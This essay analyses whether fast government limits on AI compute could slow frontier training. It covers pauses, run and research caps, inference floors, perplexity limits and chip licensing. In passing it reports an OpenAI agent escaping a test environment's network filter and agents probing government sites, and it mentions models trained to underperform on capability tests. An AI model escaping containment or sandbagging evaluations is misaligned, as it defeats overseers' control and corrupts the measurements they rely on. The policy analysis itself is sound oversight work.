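# Whether fast restrictions on computing power would slow frontier AI training

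## Training compute, inference, and what counts as slowing

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A government that wanted to slow the development of such models, perhaps to gain time for safety work or oversight, could therefore order a pause, cap the number of chips a developer may use, cut the cables between servers, check what the servers compute, or switch on controls built into the chips. If one or more governments did this quickly, and engineers installed everything correctly, would it delay powerful AI by much?

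Josh Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* addresses roughly this question. After about a week of work, he concluded that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, while stricter measures could probably delay it by at least a year. Assuming correct installation is generous because it rules out faulty equipment and careless inspectors. Even so, the restriction may never reach some chips, and developers may change how they train once the old way becomes slow. Much of the answer depends on these two possibilities.

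"Compute", the field's word for computing power, can mean either an amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the hardware that does the arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is the car's speed. A common unit for hardware is the H100, an Nvidia chip, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents.

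### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists mostly of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model processes huge quantities of text and predicts each next piece. The training software measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. It adjusts the weights a little and moves on to the next batch of text, repeating this thousands of times. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

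A model's error falls smoothly as developers use more compute to train it, provided that they also increase the data and the number of weights in the right proportion. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws, and they are the main reason to expect that less compute would mean less capable AI. Error is a less reliable guide to practical ability. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do.

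After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem. A grader scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the training software updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Developers produce rollouts through inference, which means running the model to produce outputs, the same operation used to answer a customer. Most of the work in RL is therefore inference, with bursts of weight updates in between.

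Developers also do a great deal of work outside these two stages. They run small and medium-scale experiments to decide which ideas to use in the final training run, generate synthetic training data with existing models, and train some models that they never release. The final run, which produces the released model, begins only after this work.

Inference for customers happens after training. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular product serves hundreds of millions of people, and the total over a model's life can exceed the compute used to train it.

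### Where the compute goes

Companies seldom publish how they divide their compute, so most figures are outside estimates, especially from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development (R&D, which includes training) and half for inference. Epoch AI based its estimates of OpenAI's 2024 split and Anthropic's 2025 split on press reports of the companies' spending.

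Companies disclose firmer numbers when they go public. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in January 2026, and Anthropic filed publicly in October. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times that of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing reports that most of the company's compute goes to R&D (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

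| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

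Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the operations needed and the hourly price of chips, then divided it by the company's R&D compute spending. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and without that model family it drops to about 12%.

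These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual arithmetic, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The OpenAI figure is also two years old, and the growth of RL may have changed it. Still, the error would have to be large for final runs to be more than a small share of compute. If they still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about a twentieth of all its compute.

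### Chips, racks and the exchange of gradients

Data centres hold AI chips in racks, which are cabinets that typically link tens of chips. A current rack has the computing power of very roughly 100 H100s. Dense copper connections inside the rack let its chips work almost as a single machine. The chips need to work this closely because a frontier model is too large for one chip, so the developer splits it across dozens of chips or even the low hundreds. A separate network of high-speed cables, often InfiniBand, carries data between racks.

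Training and inference both make heavy use of the links among the chips that hold one copy of a model, but they differ in what has to pass between copies. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ordinary pretraining runs many copies of the same model side by side, each on its own share of the data. Each copy processes text and makes predictions in a forward pass, then computes the gradient for its share in a backward pass. Before the next step can start, the copies must combine their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment and stay identical. A gradient is about as large as the model itself, and a step may last on the order of ten seconds, so very large amounts of data cross the network throughout the run.

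A copy that serves customers has no such need, because it can take in a user's text and produce a response regardless of what any other copy is doing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training involves around a hundred thousand times as much traffic as serving customers.

Many proposals target the network because of that gap. A government that restricted traffic between racks could, in principle, stop large training runs and leave chatbots working. But experiments small enough to fit in one rack would also continue, as would RL rollouts, which are inference and so need little traffic between copies. Researchers have also developed low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips work independently for many steps and rarely exchange compressed updates.

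### Slowdown factor and delay

The slowdown factor of a restriction is how many times longer the same training takes under it. If a three-month run would now take thirty months, the factor is ten. Delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the restriction. Neither can be inferred directly from the other, as the following invented example shows.

A hypothetical developer has 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D, not far above OpenAI's probable R&D compute at the end of 2025. It plans to use 100,000 of them for a three-month final run and the other 900,000 for experiments. A restriction then cuts each chip's useful work in a large run to a tenth of its previous level but doesn't affect small experiments. The final run now needs 3 million chip-months instead of 300,000.

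| Chips on the final run | Length of the run | Delay of this model | Chips left for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, no restriction | 3 months | none | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 months | 27 months | 900,000 |
| 300,000 | 10 months | 7 months | 700,000 |
| 500,000 | 6 months | 3 months | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 months | none | none |

The slowdown factor is ten in every restricted case, but the delay ranges from 27 months to zero. A developer with 900,000 other chips would be unlikely to accept the 30-month run. It would move some of those chips to training, which would leave fewer for experiments and delay the next model. The case in the bottom row would therefore slow the developer too.

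The arithmetic assumes that extra chips help as much as they did before, which wouldn't be true under some restrictions. Where the cables are the bottleneck, adding chips means more copies waiting on the same slow links, and the delay would be closer to the 27 months. The developer could also reduce the delay in ways that the table leaves out, such as training a smaller model and using more compute for RL, or finding a method that needs less compute for the same result.

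A company could also move chips from serving customers to R&D. One that divides its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI did in 2025, could about double its R&D compute if it stopped serving customers entirely, provided the restriction allowed this and the company could bear the loss of revenue. Few companies would do this in ordinary times, but it is easier to imagine in a race that a government had declared a matter of national security.

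The delay also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the restriction, and AI companies' compute has been growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A freeze at today's level would seriously restrict a company growing this fast, because after a year it would have about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had.

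### The largest run, total research compute, and capability

A restriction can be meant to limit the size of the largest training run, all the compute used for research, or the capability that developers reach. Policy discussions often do not distinguish between these goals.

The largest training run is the easiest to write into a rule, because a developer can estimate its compute in advance and an inspector can check it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that estimates of "training compute" usually count only the final pretraining run. The European Union's AI Act also counts the compute for all other activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This total is closer to what matters, but it still covers only one model. A limit on the largest run directly restricts perhaps a tenth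 of a leading developer's R&D compute and leaves the company free to use the rest.

How much such a limit would hold back capability is uncertain, because the most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. A cap on run size at the level of GPT-4.5 would therefore not have stopped GPT-5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI regards GPT-5 as an exception and expects growth in training compute to resume.

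A limit on total research compute is harder to get around, because a developer can't make up for a slow final run by taking compute from its experiments. It is also much harder to enforce. Research consists of many jobs, most of them small, and some of them, such as generating synthetic data, are inference and look from the outside like serving customers. A restriction that relies on detecting heavy traffic between racks would miss much of this work.

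A government would presumably care most about capability, but no one can restrict capability directly. It depends on compute, data and methods, and methods spread. Denain and Wu note that if most R&D spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor might read publications, pick up rumours, or train on a leading model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges drawn from Anthropic's model Claude. The evidence that followers need less exploration is thin. MiniMax spent a clearly larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If the theory is right, though, slowing the leader delays the first arrival of a capability by more than it delays everyone else.

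### Three tests for a restriction

Every measure must be judged on how soon it would work, how much it would slow the computing it covers, and how much computing it would leave uncovered.

We measure "how soon" from the day a government decides on a measure to the day it binds, including any time spent making and installing equipment. Some measures need only an order, while others need devices that nobody yet makes in quantity. Delay matters because fleets are growing so fast. If a measure took a year to install, a fleet growing at OpenAI's recent rate would have four times as many H100-equivalents by the time the measure took effect as it had when the government made its decision.

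"How much it slows" means how many times longer the covered workloads take once developers have adapted using methods they already have. A restriction that makes ordinary pretraining a thousand times slower may barely affect a run that exchanges updates once a day, so the estimate has to be based on the best training method still available. Assuming that developers won't adapt will overestimate the slowdown.

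Unmonitored compute is computing power that a restriction does not cover because it is hidden, foreign or exempt. The foreign and exempt parts can be very large. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the world had around 20 million by spring 2026. An order that bound only those five developers would not cover most of the world's AI chips, although many of those chips do other work and no single rival could easily gather them.

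Clymer assumes that a developer might hide 5% of its compute. Even if the other 95% stopped completely, the developer would still have a twentieth of its former capacity, so restrictions could slow training that can run on the remaining chips by at most a factor of twenty.

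## Orders and audits that need no new equipment

The quickest restrictions are orders about how companies use the chips they already have. The simplest is an order to stop training, which OpenAI did voluntarily in September 2026. On 20 September, one of its AI agents found a gap in the network filter around a test environment and reached a chatbot on the public internet. Five days later, the company paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its newest models, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

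So a company can stop within days if it wants to, though OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But OpenAI chose to stop and knew which jobs to stop. A government giving the same order to an unwilling company would need someone to check that the right jobs had stopped.

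In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested a way to make audits easier. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had recently called for tools to "pace" AI development. The group's paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, sets out four options, beginning with a temporary pause. During the pause, the government could require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. An auditor would then not have to decide whether a job was a frontier run or a harmless experiment, because both would break the rule.

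The 100% rule would also stop safety research, unless the government made an exception that auditors would struggle to police. Companies could also generate training data early and save it for later, and their engineers would go on making inference more efficient. The group therefore treats the rule as a stopgap.

Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks that a six-month pause on training runs is a poor way to slow AI progress. He thinks slowing down is most valuable when AI is close to a dangerous capability, because researchers can then study the danger directly and use better AI to help. A pause that ends before this "critical window" delays the window by six months without lengthening it. The pause may even shorten the window, because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime and developers then catch up quickly.

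This is a good argument against relying on an early pause for safety research. It is weaker against a pause meant to buy time to install something better, which is how the AI Futures Project would use one. Calero himself accepts that a pause could be right if harm arrives abruptly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation would take a very long time.

### Capping runs and capping research

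A cap on the size of training runs still allows smaller ones. The best-developed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, including reinforcement learning. Developers would report their code, data and expected FLOP to an international technical body, which could examine the model at checkpoints and pause the run.

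These limits are low compared with recent training runs. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would let people keep using such models but forbid training new ones of that size.

A fixed cap also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one of DeepSeek-R1's size after about 15 months, and would match a 10²⁵ run after a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. By the same estimate, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research into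 more efficient training, which is much more intrusive to police than large training runs.

Calero would target the source of these improvements by capping each company's total research compute, counting both the experiments that produce better methods and the final runs. Below the cap, he would add a tax that rises with research compute. He would also keep a separate limit on single runs so that a company couldn't put its whole allowance into one. Companies that showed regulators they could manage faster progress safely would get a higher cap.

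The government would count all operations that serve research, including failed runs and work bought from other companies. An inspector could roughly check the total by subtracting customer inference from the company's total compute, but a dishonest company could still label research as inference. Calero thinks the limit on single runs would help protect against this, since a very large run is harder to disguise. He also warns that a company might split itself into several legal entities, and that a cap that applied only to the leading companies would let others catch up.

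The research cap would not slow the next model much, because a company could finish a run it had already designed. Calero expects the cap to help in the medium to long term.

### Floors for customers, and a limit on new models

The AI Futures Project's second option would let some research resume after a pause. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training new models.

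The proposal requires publication because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much work is both. A company that used the 25% for capabilities would pay for the compute but have to share the results with its competitors. But if it had to publish too much, it might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments, making them less useful. The group suggests starting with a 5% minimum for safety and raising it once the rules work.

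Auditors would check that computing power reported as customer inference was actually serving customers. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' data, since either practice could let them use the permitted inference for research.

A floor that left 5% of compute for research would cut OpenAI's research compute about tenfold, since the company used about half its compute for R&D in 2025. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which makes the effective cut about fivefold. Because the floors are percentages, research compute would still grow with the company's fleet. If the fleet grew fourfold a year, research compute would return to its original level after about 20 months, although an unrestricted company would by then have ten times as much.

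Customer demand might also be too low. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on customers in the first half of 2026, so it would have to more than double that share. It might cut prices to attract more use, but if that failed, some chips would stand idle.

The third option would restrict the use of AI in AI research. Companies could use a model to do or assist research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect if AI contributes little to research, and much more if each new model speeds up work on the next. The public would also have access to a model before the company used it to build a successor, and any model capable of sabotaging research would be used in that research later than it otherwise would be.

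To enforce the age limit, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends, and that capabilities could build up without the feedback on alignment that comes from using the models. The rule also does not limit the compute that human researchers may use.

The group compared the two options using its own model of AI progress, with the floors starting once AI can fully automate software engineering. The age limit allows faster progress than the floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The floors gain most of their extra time early on, when the group thinks extra time is worth least. This result depends on the model's assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

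### Limiting capability instead of compute

These rules all restrict the inputs to AI development, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed limiting the models it produces. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

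A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that a limit on perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP cap because perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

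Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found it inadequate as a limit, partly because each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards more RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief highlights two models from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but differences that arose after pretraining gave them scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

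In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. He studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models generally. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

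If that carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might well slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into RL. Ivanov also points out that a model can have terrible perplexity and still be very capable, so companies might find ways to worsen a model's perplexity without making it less capable.

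A government could instead set limits using benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its compute floors with an index of such scores, including some from private tests. Companies might train models to underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could often detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

Its fourth and preferred option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps around 1% a month. The group admits that this is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. The option also needs competent assessors whose judgement both sides accept, so it is poorly suited to quick use.

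### Auditors inside the companies

Most of these rules depend on people with access to a company's internal records, and some evaluators now have it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

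This makes it more plausible that auditors could check compute allocations without new equipment, by comparing job records with the chips available and interviewing staff. The AI Futures Project thinks that protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough for a domestic rule even without auditors, though it would prefer to have them too.

The companies granted this access voluntarily, which is a weakness. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then narrow the access when an audit might stop a training run. Another reader compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter. An enforceable cap on compute would need a similar legal right.

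### Could the United States start at once?

The AI Futures Project says that the US government could require companies to slow down today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". For a simple pause, this seems right about the engineering but may not be right about the law.

No federal statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, according to an apparently knowledgeable reader who replied to the AI Futures Project. A president would therefore have to stretch an older law to cover them. One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. The court ruled against the government partly because no earlier president had used the law that way, and no president has used it to slow a technology either.

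The other candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government contracts first and allocate materials for national defence (Business Today, 2026). Congress wrote it to get factories to produce more, and an order to train less would do the opposite. There is some precedent for applying it to AI, since President Biden used it to make companies report on their training, according to Lawfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop restrictions on its models, and Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned of a massive legal fight. The extension Lawfare describes ran only through September 2026, so an order now would also depend on Congress having renewed the Act.

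The current administration has shown little interest in such an order. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, but it asks companies for early access to models without requiring it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order also disclaims any intent to create a licensing regime. Arnold & Porter (2026), also a law firm, reports that Trump had rejected an earlier draft twelve days before, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies against Chinese competitors. Condon reports that after OpenAI's September pause, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

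Congress could settle the legal question with a new statute. One bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. That kind of power could stop one dangerous model but would be little use for ordering a general slowdown in advance.

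How long a statute takes depends very much on the circumstances.

| Decision | Counted from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own pause, 2026 | Agent's escape from its test environment | 5 days |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | 11 September attacks | 7 days |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Declaration of the Covid-19 emergency | 14 days |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 11 September attacks | 45 days |
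| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron's bankruptcy | 8 months |
| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | 22 months |

The same reader expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years from the start of the process, since agencies usually need 12 to 24 months to write one after a statute passes. That seems too pessimistic for a pause, because Congress could put a simple prohibition in the statute itself, and agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause. The estimate is more plausible for a system of research caps, taxes and safety exemptions, which needs definitions and staff. A court could suspend either measure while companies challenged it.

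A pause might take only weeks to put in place after a serious shock, but a year would be fast without one. The government could shorten the wait by drafting the bill and testing the audits beforehand, which is why the AI Futures Project wants the government to pilot its proposals.

Companies could also slow down together without waiting for Congress, but doing so might break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). A government order would largely avoid this problem because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

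### Agreements between rival states

A domestic order lasts only as long as the country is willing to let others catch up, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could give the United States about a year at most. An agreement with China could last much longer, but it would also need much better checks.

A government can punish a company in its own country that lies and protect an employee who reports it, but it has no such power in a rival state. The rival government might run a secret project itself, and it could pressure the employees and auditors who would otherwise expose it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly says that national governments already have ways to enforce restraint among companies, while nobody plays that role between states.

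He also uses an example to show why assurance matters. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. The country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so even a selfish country may do better to hold back. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other. This is more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, though it won't help if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

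MIRI's draft treaty shows how much checking a cautious agreement might involve. It builds on earlier work such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and would start with the United States and China. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring a training run, and five years to reach 10²⁴, its threshold for banning one. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore do some research but could not, on their own, carry out a prohibited run.

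American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve training runs above the monitoring threshold. States could demand short-notice inspections, and their intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declaration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also want interviews with researchers and checks that permitted runs use only approved methods.

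Almost none of this could start in a week. MIRI expects countries to begin with information sharing and joint tests of verification, and to negotiate binding limits later. Two governments that suddenly wanted to stop training would need a cruder measure, most obviously the 100% inference rule. But each would have to know that the other's busy chips were serving customers and not training a model. Devices attached to the network might provide that assurance if somebody had built and tested them beforehand.

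Without them, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips temporarily. MIRI's draft similarly requires an individual facility to close if inspectors can't verify what its chips are doing. Inspectors can check that a known data centre is off by watching its power supply, without reading any of its software, but they would still have to find undeclared data centres. A national shutdown would also take away most of the chips that serve customers, along with those used for training.

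## Controls built into AI chips

An inspector who shuts down a data centre has to keep checking that it stays off. Chipmakers could instead make chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission for them to run. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can load the permission by hand, without connecting the chip to the internet. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version for chips already in use.

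### How a licence stops a chip

The regulator first creates a private cryptographic key, which can sign messages, and a matching public key, which can only confirm that a signature is genuine. It keeps the private key secret, and the chipmaker stores the public key in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware.

The regulator lets a chip run by signing a small file called a licence. It contains the chip's identity number, the licence's serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second.

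When the chip starts, its firmware checks for a licence that names this chip, and verifies that the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before and that the regulator's signature is genuine. The chip does no computing until it has a valid licence. It then records the serial number, so that the owner can't reuse the licence, and adds the licence's computing allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and at zero the chip halts until it gets another licence.

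A regulator can therefore stop a chip without reaching it or knowing where it is. But the chip will keep running until it has used up the licences already issued. Shorter licences would make a halt quicker, but Petrie thinks a chip's secure memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip could record only 50 over five years, each would have to last about five weeks. Instead, the chip could produce a random number at each start-up for the regulator to sign. This would remove the need to record licences but require more frequent contact with the regulator.

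The meter counts only cycles, so its readings can't distinguish training from serving customers. A regulator who wanted to slow training but keep chatbots running could license part of a company's chips and let the company choose what to run. The regulator could also renew licences only after auditors had seen evidence of what the chips were doing, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Part II* of their work on chip controls.

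### Licences on chips already in use

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, chipmakers could deploy it within a year, on new chips and, through a firmware update, on chips already sold. He called the development times rough. They are plausible partly because Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the main security features needed, such as a check that blocks unsigned or outdated firmware. Petrie also thought it would probably be simpler to develop than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, which had to detect when a chip was being used for mining.

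That best case would have ended in spring 2025, but no chipmaker appears to have shipped such firmware for AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. He judged that licensing built on the security features of existing chips needed engineering but no fundamental research, while a version that could withstand a hostile state still needed research and development. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features by licence. The lack of such firmware for AI chips therefore seems to leave Petrie's estimate untested more than it disproves it.

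A government that wanted to act quickly would depend heavily on the chipmakers, because the chips accept only firmware signed by their maker. Google and other companies with their own AI chips would each have to write a version. Owners would then have to install the update and prove, with a report signed by the chip, that the old firmware could no longer run. Petrie warns that physical attacks could still defeat the system, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. The system is probably secure enough for chips held by an American company that inspectors can visit, but much less so for chips held by a government with its own laboratories.

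### Checking where chips are

Location checks are closer to ordinary use. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles and need only a software update.

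In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said country-level location checks could be implemented immediately. That assessment has held up fairly well. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips similarly (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

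Nvidia announced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It is now generally available and free, and Nvidia says it shows customers their chips by data centre. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that this could reveal which country a chip is in. But customers choose whether to use the service, and Nvidia would not say whether the service could prevent smuggling.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster's account is second-hand and Nvidia has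 not confirmed it, but it fits the demonstrations better than the association's statement does.

The Chip Security Act may soon become law. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that it is included in the annual defence bill. The text of that bill was out by 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic inspections alone would satisfy this requirement. If the final text is similar and passes this month, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027, and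 even then it might not involve any new technology.

The Act would do little to slow training. It covers exported chips, while most leading developers are American, and a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster also wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would have been much closer to an off-switch. But the Act's 2025 text, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it, rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

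### Secure execution modes

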